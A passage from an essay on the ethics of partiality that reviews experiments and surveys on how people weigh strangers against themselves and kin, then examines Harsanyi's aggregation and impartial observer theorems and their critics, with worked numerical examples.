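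Some students even put a negative weight on the other person's money. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of them fixed allocations of tokens and let them choose how much each token would be worth, from nothing to 10 cents. In one case, the student had 10 tokens and a stranger had 130. At 10 cents a token, the student would get $1 and the stranger $13. Choosing 6 cents would cost the student 40 cents and the stranger $5.20. Seven of the 34 chose less than 10 cents in this case, and eight did so in at least one of the five cases. Four of those eight still made choices that fit a single set of preferences, so their dislike of falling behind was as consistent as other students' generosity.

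It is less clear that the experiments measure how much people care. When a token was worth the same to both people, Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 per cent on average. In two double-blind experiments that Andreoni and Miller mention, where even the experimenters could not know who gave what, people gave 9 and 15 per cent. Some of the apparent concern for strangers is probably a wish not to look mean. A utility function can include that wish, but not as a weight on the stranger's welfare.

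### How concern falls with social distance

An anonymous student is only one sort of other person. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin (2006) studied how generosity changes with closeness in *Social Discounting*. In their procedure, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, with the closest at number 1. They then choose between some amount of money for themselves and $75 for the person at a given position on the list. The experimenter varies the first amount to find the most that the participant would forgo. Jones and Rachlin found that this amount fits a hyperbola:

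v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is the amount the participant gives up, N is the other person's position on the list, V is the amount the participant would give up for someone at zero distance, and k measures how steeply generosity falls as N increases.

Suppose V is $75 and k is 0.05, a value chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The participant would forgo $50 for the tenth person on the list and $12.50 for the hundredth. A dollar for the tenth person therefore counts two thirds as much to her as a dollar for herself, and a dollar for the hundredth counts one sixth as much. The decline is steepest near the top of the list. The amount falls by 30 per cent between the first and tenth person, and by about 7.5 per cent between the ninety-first and hundredth.

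Because weight declines more slowly as people become less close, someone can be very partial towards each friend and still care a great deal about strangers in total. If we extended this curve to eight billion people, the weights on the first hundred would add up to about 35 and the weights on everybody else to about 360. Someone with these weights would rather give a dollar to each stranger in the world than a dollar to each person she knows. But we can infer very little about the eight-billionth person from a curve fitted to a hundred, and nobody could rank that many people by closeness.

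*Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task* (2025) reports that psychologists increasingly use social discounting, which is meant to measure caring, as an indicator of prosocial behaviour. The measure has at least two weaknesses. Money given to a husband or a flatmate often benefits the giver too, through shared expenses such as groceries, so the amount people give up for those closest to them may partly reflect self-interest. The choices are also usually hypothetical, and Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) point out in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* that large laboratory rewards almost always are. People may be more generous with imaginary money than they would be with their own.

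### Dividing money between other people

How much weight a person gives herself can obscure how she weighs other people against one another. Someone who keeps every token might still think a cousin and a stranger matter equally. Fisman and his colleagues added a three-person experiment to separate the two comparisons when they published their work as *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007).

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries about a choice in which they could keep nothing for themselves. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, mostly by telephone, told respondents to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour,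 or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a further question, the two people were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

On average, respondents gave 63 per cent of the money to the person closer to them. Family received the largest share in 55 of the 60 countries. When each respondent's answers were averaged, 27 per cent of respondents split the money equally, 6 per cent gave everything to the closer person, and 60 per cent favoured the closer person without giving them everything. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but country of residence explained only 8 per cent of the variation between individuals.

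To turn a split into weights, we need to know how quickly the value of extra money falls as the recipient gets more. Cappelen and his co-authors assume that value rises with the logarithm of the amount, which implies that people divide the money in proportion to the weights they give the recipients. Someone who gives 63.4 per cent to a friend and 36.6 per cent to a stranger then gives the stranger 58 per cent of the friend's weight. If value rises with the square root of the amount instead, the same split implies 76 per cent. An equal split implies equal weights on either assumption, so the survey identifies impartial people more reliably than it measures how partial the others are.

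The respondents gave up nothing of their own, so the survey does not measure how much they would sacrifice for anyone. Someone who cares equally little about everyone would count as fully universalist. The answers do have some link with behaviour. Within a country, people who split equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to the closer person. In a large review that the paper cites, favouritism towards one's own group, measured by cooperation, was as strong with hypothetical stakes as with real ones.

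Their treatment of people who favoured strangers is more questionable. They reversed the answers of 6.8 per cent of respondents, typically people who had given the more distant person everything every time, because they suspected confusion or recording errors. They had some evidence for this, because among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave the most were the least likely to say they had helped a stranger. But the correction would also record anyone who sincerely put strangers first as putting them last. They repeated their analyses with the uncorrected answers and nearly all gave very similar results, so the averages probably don't depend on the correction.

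### What people would do and what they think is right

The same survey directly compared caring with moral judgement. A randomly chosen half of the respondents heard the question as described above, while the others were told to suppose they were doing what they thought was morally right. The share for the closer person was only 0.6 percentage points lower with the moral wording. Among respondents who heard the moral wording, telling them to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no statistically significant difference. This counts against the idea that people favour their own group because they think its members are more deserving.

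Cappelen and his co-authors infer that moral views are the main reason people depart from equal treatment, though not the only one. In an earlier version, *Moral Universalism* (2022), they wrote that the variation between people "almost entirely reflects" differences in moral views. The later claim is safer, but even it is hard to infer from the averages alone, because different people answered the two questions.

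If half the population would give a friend 75 per cent but think 50 per cent is right, and the other half would give 50 per cent but think 75 per cent is right, both wordings would produce an average of 62.5 per cent, although everyone would be 25 points away from their own standard. The first half resembles Singer, who thinks he favours his family too much, and the second resembles the effective altruist who said he helps others in spite of what is morally right. People in the second group are presumably much rarer, so the two groups are unlikely to cancel out so neatly. To measure the gap within a person, a researcher would have to ask the same respondents both questions, preferably with enough time in between that they didn't simply repeat their first answer.

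People may also report little gap between how much they would give and how much they think they should when nothing is at stake. These questions are not very different for a respondent who has no money to lose and no friend waiting for it. Singer's difficulty is with his actual income and his actual mother, so a survey about an imaginary $1,000 could miss it completely.

### Judgements about people who help

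In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) studied moral judgement by having Americans recruited online read short stories and rate the main character. They didn't ask participants what they would do themselves. In one story, John helps a new neighbour move her furniture in. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In another version, both are moving in, and he helps one rather than the other.

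In the first study, 209 participants rated how morally good the character was from 1 to 7. When only one person needed help, they rated a character who helped a stranger slightly higher (6.27) than one who helped a relative (6.07). When the character had to choose between a stranger and a relative, they rated the one who helped the relative higher (5.35 versus 4.91). A second study with 193 people found the same pattern.

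The fourth study had 305 participants. It added a version in which John stays in his apartment and plays video games, and it measured obligation as well as goodness. Both scales ran from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral.

| What the character does | Moral goodness: stranger | Moral goodness: relative | Obligation fulfilled: stranger | Obligation fulfilled: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the only person in need | 7.73 | 7.63 | 6.52 | 6.89 |
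| Helps this person instead of the other | 5.80 | 6.35 | 5.20 | 6.27 |
| Fails to help the only person in need | 4.80 | 4.28 | 4.88 | 4.30 |

Participants recognised a stronger obligation to relatives, but they did not condemn the man who helped a stranger instead of his cousin. They rated his goodness at 5.80, which is above neutral, and his obligation rating of 5.20 means that on average they thought he had neither fulfilled nor violated an obligation. They thought much worse of the man who ignored his cousin to play video games.

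These ratings can't be converted into weights. If a higher goodness rating meant that the person helped ought to count for more, the first study would imply that strangers matter more than cousins when only one of them needs help, and less when both do. A better explanation is that people give extra credit for help nobody could have demanded. Praise for helping a stranger is therefore poor evidence that people think strangers ought to count equally. The obligation ratings are a closer measure of how much people think others ought to count.

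People's views of what is right also depend on the helper's role. In the fifth study, with 388 participants, some of the stories were about people whose jobs require impartiality. In one, a professor named Debbie gets emails from two students who want advice about graduate school, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. Participants thought better of Debbie if she met the student she didn't know, and judged that she had better fulfilled her obligations. The same participants would presumably not object if Debbie helped her cousin's daughter move house. If weights can represent these judgements at all, the weight on a relative has to change with the role the helper is acting in.

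### Using measured weights in a moral argument

Suppose a perfect experiment showed that everyone gives a stranger a tenth of the weight they give themselves. Singer could accept the result and still say that everyone, himself included, gives strangers too little weight, because his claim is about how people ought to behave.

Surveys of moral opinion record only what people believe, though they seem more relevant because the respondents are at least answering the right question. If the average answer determined the right one, a stranger's fair share would be about 20 percentage points higher in Ethiopia than in China. It would also fall by nearly 5 points as a person aged from 20 to 80, because older respondents to the universalism survey gave less to strangers. A moral relativist might accept the first of these results, but would still need a philosophical argument for relativism, since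 the survey can show only that opinions differ.

A more modest proposal is to treat common moral judgements as evidence, as philosophers often treat their own intuitions. If most people who consider the case carefully think that John owes his cousin more than a stranger, that may be some reason to believe he does. The strength of that reason depends on why they think so. As McManus and colleagues note, people's tendency to favour relatives in their own decisions fits the evolutionary theory of kin altruism, which holds that natural selection favours helping those who share our genes.

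If natural selection also explains the judgement about John, a utilitarian can say that people would make it whether or not it was true. A defender of partiality can answer that caring more about our relatives isn't a mistake just because natural selection may have made us do it. Both sides expect the same ratings in the story about John, so collecting more ratings won't settle the disagreement.

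The measurements are more useful against arguments that rely on claims about psychology. Some people reject impartial ethics because they think all generosity is secretly selfish, but eleven students gave every token away whenever it was worth more to a stranger, which is evidence against that claim. The ratings of Debbie are evidence against the claim that common sense always puts family first. Others object that human beings can't give equal weight to a friend and a stranger. About a quarter of the people in the universalism survey did so, although they gave up nothing of their own.

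## Harsanyi's argument from coherence to a weighted sum

Singer spends more on his family than on strangers, but he thinks he ought to weigh their interests equally. John Harsanyi's theory can describe both attitudes because it gives each person two sets of preferences. A person's personal preferences are their ordinary ones, which may favour themselves and those close to them. Their moral preferences are the ones they have when they try to weigh everyone's interests equally.

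In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), the economist Philippe Mongin traces the distinction to a 1955 article in which Harsanyi called the two sets of preferences "subjective" and "ethical". Two years earlier, Harsanyi had described an impartial judge as someone who chooses between social systems without knowing what position he or "those near to his heart" would have. He wanted moral preferences to exclude favouritism towards one's family as well as selfishness.

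The mother with money for one summer school place could have both sets of preferences. Her personal preferences, which give her son a weight of 1 and the stranger's daughter a weight of 0.1, rank a place for her son first. If her moral preferences give everyone a weight of 1, they rank a place for the stranger's daughter first. Each ranking can satisfy the axioms and has its own utility function.

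Harsanyi argued that moral preferences must follow a sum of people's utilities. Earlier utilitarians had mostly taken summing for granted. Bentham said to sum everyone's good, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in his work to justify summing in particular. Harsanyi's two main theorems were meant to provide that justification. The aggregation theorem starts from what is good for each person under risk, and the impartial observer theorem starts from someone who might turn out to be any member of society.

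### Ann, Bob and the fruit

The aggregation theorem has three premises. The first two are that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person is coherent, and that the moral ranking of prospects is coherent. The third, ex ante Pareto, connects these rankings. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The principle is called "ex ante", or "beforehand", because it applies to the chances people have before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of what people prefer, while Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in stating it in terms of what is good for them.

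Their example is about dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann and a strawberry is worth 0.4 to Bob. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to find *x*, the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

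Suppose Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut. By ex ante Pareto, this outcome is better than two coconuts and worse than two bananas, so it must be morally equal to some gamble between them. Suppose that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of two bananas. The outcome then has a moral value of 0.7, which we call *w*. Suppose also that a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob has a value of 0.3, which we call *v*.

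Next, we replace Ann's banana with an apple. The apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, so it is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the banana and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way. By ex ante Pareto, an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore as good overall as a 60 per cent chance of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, which is worth 0.7, and two coconuts otherwise. The apple and coconut are therefore worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob are worth 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12.

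To combine the apple and the strawberry, we compare two ways of using a coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under either arrangement, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The arrangements are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Shared luck is worth half of *x*. Opposite luck is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.12, or 0.27. It follows that *x* is 0.54. In general,

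x = a·w + s·v

where *a* is the apple's utility for Ann and *s* is the strawberry's utility for Bob. If *w* and *v* were both 0.5, *x* would be 0.50.

The coin flip explains why the utilities are added. Ex ante Pareto makes benefits that arrive together equivalent to benefits that arrive separately with the same probabilities, and expected utility theory already adds up benefits that arrive separately. If the two people have opposite luck, one is certain to get a coconut while the other gets something better, and anyone who minds that will object to this step.

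Harsanyi also relied on a theorem that doesn't use probability, which the economist Marcus Fleming first proved in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only for two people, nobody else's situation affects which is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it by taking a small amount of apple for Ann as the unit and dividing everyone's fruit into steps that each matter morally as much as that amount. The better outcome is then the one with more steps in total. This yields a sum, but the steps already include whatever weight the moral ranking gives each person, so if the ranking gives Ann more weight, her fruit contains more steps.

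### Where the weights come from

The weights 0.7 and 0.3 were assumptions, and none of the premises supports them over any other pair. If both people get bananas, the formula has to give 1, so the weights must add up to 1. Ex ante Pareto rules out a weight of zero, because making one person better off without affecting the other must count as an improvement. The premises therefore allow Ann any weight between 0 and 1, including 0.99.

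The choice of weights can change which option is better. Suppose we could instead give Ann a pear, worth 0.3 to her, and Bob a plum, worth 0.8 to him. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this option has a value of 0.45, so the apple and the strawberry are better. With equal weights, it has a value of 0.55, so the pear and the plum are better.

Harsanyi's conclusion can look stronger because we can also state it as an unweighted sum. If Ann's scale runs from 0 to 7 and Bob's from 0 to 3, the apple is worth 4.2 and the strawberry 1.2, for a total of 5.4. If both scales run from 0 to 5, the total is 3 + 2, or 5. Changing the scales changes nothing about what is good for Ann or Bob. Both totals are unweighted sums, but they rank the pear and the plum differently because the choice of scales sets the weights. An unweighted sum of this kind therefore doesn't show that Ann and Bob count equally. Greaves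 defends Harsanyi on other matters but accepts that he established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

A weight of 0.7 can have two explanations. The moral ranking may favour Ann, or a banana may do her more good than it does Bob. To tell these apart, we need to compare how much good fruit does for different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome thought the theorem presupposes such comparisons, that Richard Jeffrey thought they follow from it, and that Jacob Nebel has more recently argued that it does neither. They agree with Nebel. Harsanyi himself held that a rational and impartial person must act as if she compared people's utilities, even if she lacks the facts to do so objectively. He likened her to a rational gambler, who must act as if she assigned probabilities even when she doesn't know the objective chances. The analogy seems fair, but a person who secretly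 favours Ann also acts as if Ann gained more, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by how someone acts.

Suppose we can compare Ann's welfare with Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then add the Principle of Impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. If Ann is at level 4 and Bob at level 9, swapping their levels makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Raising either person from 4 to 9 must then add the same amount to the total, so both must have the same utility function of welfare, apart from a constant that never affects a comparison.

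The principle does not imply that both people should have a weight of 0.5 on the fruit scales. Suppose a coconut leaves both at a welfare level of 0, while a banana raises Ann to 7 and Bob to 3, and utility is proportional to welfare. Treating them impartially then requires a weight of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob. Weights of 0.5 would count each unit of Bob's welfare more than twice as much as each unit of Ann's. We could avoid comparing their welfare by measuring everybody from 0 to 1 and giving everybody the same weight, but somebody who hardly cares about fruit would then have as much influence over its distribution as somebody who loves it.

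Impartiality also conflicts with people's different attitudes to risk. Suppose that Ann's utility equals her welfare, and that Bob's is *k* times the square root of his, because he is more cautious. If they swap welfare levels 0 and 1, the sum of their utilities stays the same only if *k* is 1. If they swap levels 4 and 9, it stays the same only if 4 + 3*k* equals 9 + 2*k*, which makes *k* 5, so no single value of *k* makes every swap neutral.

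Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the consequence that everyone must have the same attitude to risk in welfare, though they call it incredible. The consequence is easier to believe about what is good for people than about what they prefer. A defender of impartiality could say that Bob is too cautious for his own good, but could not then let Bob's preferences settle which gambles are good for him. If we respect both people's preferences about risk, we must give up either another of the theorem's premises or the claim that every swap is neutral.

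### An equal chance of being anyone

The impartial observer theorem seems to provide the weights without assuming them. In 1945, the economist William Vickrey suggested that we imagine choosing which economy to join, knowing how each distributes income and having an equal chance of being any person in it. Vickrey's observer evaluates these incomes by her own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's takes on both the tastes and the circumstances of the person she becomes. If she becomes Bob, she will like strawberries as much as he does.

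Besides equal chances, Harsanyi's argument requires the observer to be coherent and to satisfy a principle of acceptance. By this principle, when she compares two prospects as Bob, she must prefer whichever is better for Bob. If *j* stands for each of the *n* people she might become, she evaluates a social outcome *x* by the average

V(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ(x)

where vⱼ(x) is the value to her of being person *j* in that outcome. The sum again comes from expected utility theory, because the observer averages over the people she might be as she would average over any other possibilities.

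Acceptance determines how an observer compares fruits within Ann's life, but not how she compares Ann's life with Bob's. Suppose one observer, Carol, values being Ann with a coconut at 0.2 and with a banana at 0.9. She must then put Ann's apple 60 per cent of the way between them, at 0.62. Another observer, Dan, assigns different values than Carol does to the ends of Ann's and Bob's scales.

| | Carol | Dan |
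|---|---|---|
| Being Ann: coconut, banana | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Being Bob: coconut, banana | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Pear for Ann, plum for Bob | 0.475 | 0.55 |

Carol and Dan are both coherent, accept Ann's and Bob's tastes, and give themselves an equal chance of being either person. They still disagree about which fruit to hand out. Carol's values imply weights for Ann and Bob in the ratio 7 to 3, and Dan's imply 4 to 6.

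Mongin proves that this holds in general. Coherence, equal chances and acceptance imply a utilitarian formula for each observer, but the formulas may differ. To get a single formula for everybody, Harsanyi also needs every observer to have the same preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Mongin shows that the other premises aren't enough without this one, and notes that Harsanyi's formal presentation can make them seem sufficient.

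Harsanyi argued for this uniformity on the grounds that psychological causes explain each person's tastes, so imagining being Bob means imagining living under the causes that shaped Bob's preferences. Because the same psychological laws hold for everyone, Carol and Dan would make the same prediction of anyone's satisfaction from that person's position and the causes of their tastes, if they knew the laws. Harsanyi admitted that no one knows psychology well enough to do this, but he attributed the remaining disagreement to ignorance.

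Mongin replies that predicting how satisfied someone is differs from preferring to be that person. He adapts La Fontaine's fable about a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker. The banker might prefer to be the shoemaker, and the shoemaker might prefer to be the banker, worries included. Their preferences would be opposite even if each understood the other's life perfectly and correctly predicted how satisfied the other is.

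I think this objection works only against an argument from preferences. If there were facts about whose life goes better, observers who cared only about how well each life goes would not disagree as the banker and the shoemaker do. Mongin allows for this option. But the argument would then start from comparisons of welfare that are the same for everyone, which a utilitarian needed in the first place. It would also need another reason for averaging them, since the usual theorem derives averages from preferences.

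The assumption of equal chances is also disputed. Harsanyi reasoned that an impartial observer should judge as if she did not know who she was, and that she should therefore give herself an equal chance of being each person. Mongin accepts the first step for the sake of argument but points out that many probability theorists reject the second. They let a person who knows nothing start with any consistent probabilities. On this view, an observer who thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of being Ann is as ignorant as one who thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The first observer will give Ann more weight, and in Mongin's version of the theorem her beliefs determine exactly how much more.

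Mongin admits that readers may find unequal weights hard to accept in an argument about impartiality. I would go further, because an observer who favours Ann because she expects to be Ann shows the kind of self-interest that the thought experiment was supposed to neutralise. The natural repair is to require equal chances, whatever the observer believes, because people ought to count equally. The economist Edi Karni did something close to this in 1998. Mongin reports that Karni took a similar theorem and added an axiom that makes the observer give each person the same probability, so the formula has equal weights. Greaves mentions versions of the aggregation theorem that get equal weights from an added axiom of anonymity. In all these theorems, the equal weights come from the added axiom. Mongin says of the equal chances that if we read them as a moral requirement, we have assumed the equality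 that we hoped to derive.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Even with equal weights, Harsanyi's sum might not be a sum of welfare. In the 1970s and 1980s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent how people choose between gambles. But utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go. Sen said Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so could not show that social welfare was their sum.

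Suppose that Ann and Bob have equal weights and that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare. As with the logarithms in the discussion of average utilitarianism, the sum of these utilities is higher when each person has 5 units of welfare than when one has 10 and the other has none, although a utilitarian should be indifferent. The resulting view satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it is prioritarianism, on which a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the person who receives it.

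The same square root also describes caution about risk. For Ann alone, 5 units for certain has a utility of about 2.2, while an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of about 1.6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one life. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if gambles should be evaluated by expected welfare, and to prioritarianism if caution about welfare is right.

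The economist John Weymark, who examined the dispute in 1991, added that even the sum depends on which numbers we choose to represent utility. If we squared Ann's utilities, they would still rank the fruits in her order of preference, but we would have to take their square roots before averaging them over gambles or adding them to Bob's. The moral ranking would be the same, but its formula would no longer be a simple sum. Weymark therefore thought that nobody should read ethical significance into the formula.

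Harsanyi and Sen argued about this in print but made little progress. Harsanyi accused Sen of agreeing to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he described as a "camouflage operation". The accusation doesn't answer Sen's question of why anyone should regard those utilities as amounts of welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer him by starting with a utilitarian who already has a measure of everyone's welfare, comparable between people, and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. The measure agrees with each person's own ranking of those outcomes but need not agree with their choices between gambles. Apart from some technical conditions, such as enough variety in the available outcomes, the crucial assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to gambles while satisfying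 Harsanyi's conditions of coherence and the part of ex ante Pareto that applies when two prospects are equally good for each person.

They prove that the utilitarian's measure of welfare must then match the utilities that represent people's choices between gambles, apart from the zero point and the unit. The utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of her welfare numbers. Because she also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, she must rank them by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities too. Given enough variety in the outcomes, the two sums can produce the same ranking only if the numbers in them are linearly related. Any other observer who satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the utilitarian's welfare numbers, with positive weights.

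Suppose again that Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their welfare. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving 10 units to Ann, giving 10 to Bob, and giving each of them 5. To satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, she would have to rank these outcomes by a weighted sum of the square roots. She is indifferent between the first two outcomes, so the weights must be equal, but equal weights make the even split better than either. She therefore can't extend her ranking as the crucial assumption requires, and the assumption is false whenever people are cautious about welfare in this way.

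Fleurbaey and Mongin defend it as something that Harsanyi's utilitarian followers would accept. They point out that none of their assumptions alone makes the two scales agree, and that they are trying to answer Sen, not to establish utilitarianism. I think they do answer him, because someone who adds up welfare and accepts Harsanyi's conditions can't also say that people's utilities are irrelevant to welfare. But Broome's philosophy enthusiast, who sensibly prefers one hour for certain to an even chance of two hours or none, is a reason to doubt that a utilitarian should accept the conditions if they apply to people's actual preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin also say that they don't prove equal weights, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

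Greaves thinks that Sen and Weymark ask for something that doesn't exist. Suppose workers are moving cube-shaped boxes, and one of them asks whether a box twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the length of each side, and no if it means twice the volume. Until the workers choose a meaning, they can agree about which boxes are bigger, but the question has no answer. In her view, the word "well-being" was similar before decision theory. Utilitarians could often say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but their use of the word didn't determine how much better.

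If Greaves is right, Harsanyi could have stipulated that differences in welfare are differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This would make a vague word more precise, as a physicist does by deciding that "mass" will mean the mass of an object at rest. Utilitarianism would then have a definite meaning, and the theorem would show that, given the premises, its weighted form is true. She also thinks that Fleurbaey and Mongin gain nothing from their extra measure of welfare, since a symbol in a theorem can't make a vague notion precise.

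Her claim depends on there being no better independent measure. She considers counting the steps between one level of happiness and the next, or measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness, and argues that neither necessarily reflects how much a change matters to a person. Utilities derived from rankings of gambles at least have some connection with importance. She calls her discussion sketchy and her conclusion tentative.

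Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a stronger rival, in which we ask which exchanges are better. If exchanging a coconut for an apple is as good for Ann as exchanging an apple for a banana, the apple is halfway between the coconut and the banana. If the apple is also as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the banana, the two methods disagree, and Sen can say that the 0.6 partly reflects her caution. Greaves could answer that judgements about exchanges are too vague to settle the matter, and for most of us they may be. But people do make them, and can do so without thinking about gambles, so I doubt that the older notion was empty enough for her reply to succeed.

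Despite this dispute, Sen and Greaves must rank every division of the fruit in the same way if they accept Harsanyi's premises and agree on each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and on the weights. If the utilities are square roots of some independent quantity of welfare, Sen will call the ranking prioritarian. Greaves will call it utilitarian, because she stipulates that the square roots are the amounts of welfare. The choice of label doesn't change how much fruit Ann or Bob gets or help us choose the weights.

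### What a partial agent can accept

The partial parent, with weights of 1 on itself, 2 on its child and 0.1 on a stranger, satisfies every premise of the aggregation theorem if we take expected welfare as the measure of what is good for each person. Its ranking is coherent, and because all its weights are positive, it prefers any prospect that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. If the parent offered this as its moral ranking, Harsanyi could not use the aggregation theorem to object. He would have to add impartiality, which the ranking violates because it gives a score of 10 to an outcome in which the child has 5 and the stranger nothing, but only 0.5 if the two change places.

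Achmiz would refuse to add the impartiality premise, since he denies that he has to rank outcomes from no one's point of view. The premise is a moral principle, and the theorem doesn't make it irrational for him to reject it. Impartiality is plausible for a judge or a government dividing up a budget, but much less obviously required of a parent paying for one place at a summer school.

The egoist, by contrast, violates ex ante Pareto if we apply it to the egoist's own preferences. It gives everyone else zero weight, so it doesn't care whether a stranger gains when its own position stays the same. But ex ante Pareto is about which prospects are better overall, and an egoist can agree that the stranger's gain is better overall while still being indifferent to it. Coherence doesn't require anyone to prefer what is better overall, so the egoist needs a further reason to adopt the principle as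 a rule for its own preferences.

The same gap exists for someone whose moral preferences Harsanyi would approve of. If the mother's moral preferences rank the stranger's place first and her personal preferences rank her son's first, both rankings can be coherent, and each can be a weighted sum. She still has to decide which to act on. Harsanyi's premises constrain how she ranks outcomes when she is trying to be impartial, but they don't require her to always try.

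## Which premise each critic of utilitarianism gives up

When economists lost faith in adding up utilities, Abram Bergson recommended that they describe social welfare with a function of any form, chosen to fit their own ethical judgements. Harsanyi (1955) took up this proposal in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem removes most of the freedom to choose the function's form, because anyone who accepts the theorem's premises has to use a weighted sum of individual utilities.

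Coherence and ex ante Pareto provide a weighted sum, but we need three more premises to conclude that everyone ought to act as a utilitarian. The first is impartiality, which gives everyone the same utility function of welfare. The second is what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives them at least as much expected welfare. The third is that people ought to do whatever the moral ranking puts first. A critic can reject any of these premises.

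| Critic | What the critic rejects |
|---|---|
| Partial agent | Impartiality |
| Egoist | The strict part of ex ante Pareto, and impartiality |
| Someone who values a forest for its own sake | Ex ante Pareto, even when everyone is indifferent |
| Prioritarian | Ex ante Pareto for gambles, or Bernoulli's hypothesis |
| Someone who wants people to have fair chances | Independence, for the moral ranking |
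| Someone who thinks one person's loss can't be set against others' gains | Completeness, for the moral ranking |
| Someone who accepts the moral ranking and acts on personal preferences | The claim that people ought to do what ranks first |

The partial parent, with weights of 1, 2 and 0.1, gives up the least. The parent keeps coherence and ex ante Pareto, and has to defend only the unequal weights.

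### The egoist and the forest

In 1955, Harsanyi used a weaker form of Pareto, which requires only that two prospects be equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. An egoist satisfies this, because "everyone" includes the egoist. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, the weights in this version of the theorem need not be positive. It allows weights of 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else, and it also allows a weight of −1 for a stranger.

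The strict form excludes both. An egoist who gives other people's welfare zero weight and calls the resulting ranking moral has to say that only their own pain is bad, which is very hard to believe.

Ethical egoism, the moral theory, does not have this implication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, it holds that people ought to produce the outcome that is best for themselves even if it is worse overall. An ethical egoist therefore has to reject only the claim about what people ought to do.

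Someone who values a forest for its own sake objects to Pareto for a different reason. If nobody will ever see a forest and its survival affects nobody's welfare, Harsanyi's principle implies that it makes no difference whether the forest burns. He intended this, because he wanted to exclude "impersonal cultural values" and the supposed interests of a state apart from its members. Yet many people think it would be wrong for the last survivor of a disaster to destroy the remaining plants, even though nobody would be left to miss them. A defender of Pareto can answer that only a callous person would want to do this, but that nothing of value would be lost.

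Anyone who rejects Pareto here must also sometimes prefer what is worse for everyone. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 10 and the forest counts for 2 units, so the outcome scores 22 if the forest survives and 20 if it burns. A gamble with a 95 per cent chance that the forest survives and both people stay at 10, and a 5 per cent chance that it burns and both fall to 0, scores 20.9. The forest's defender therefore prefers the gamble to losing the forest for certain, though it lowers each person's expected welfare from 10 to 9.5. Continuity implies that some such risk is acceptable however little the forest counts. People who would accept small sacrifices to save a species may not mind this consequence, but they can't claim to be acting for anybody's benefit.

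### The prioritarian's choice between gambles

Suppose a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, takes the moral value of a person's welfare to be its square root. We can give Ann and Bob 0.45 units each for certain, or give each of them an even chance of 1 unit or nothing.

| | Expected welfare per person | Expected square root per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for certain | 0.45 | 0.67 |
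| Even chance of 1 or 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

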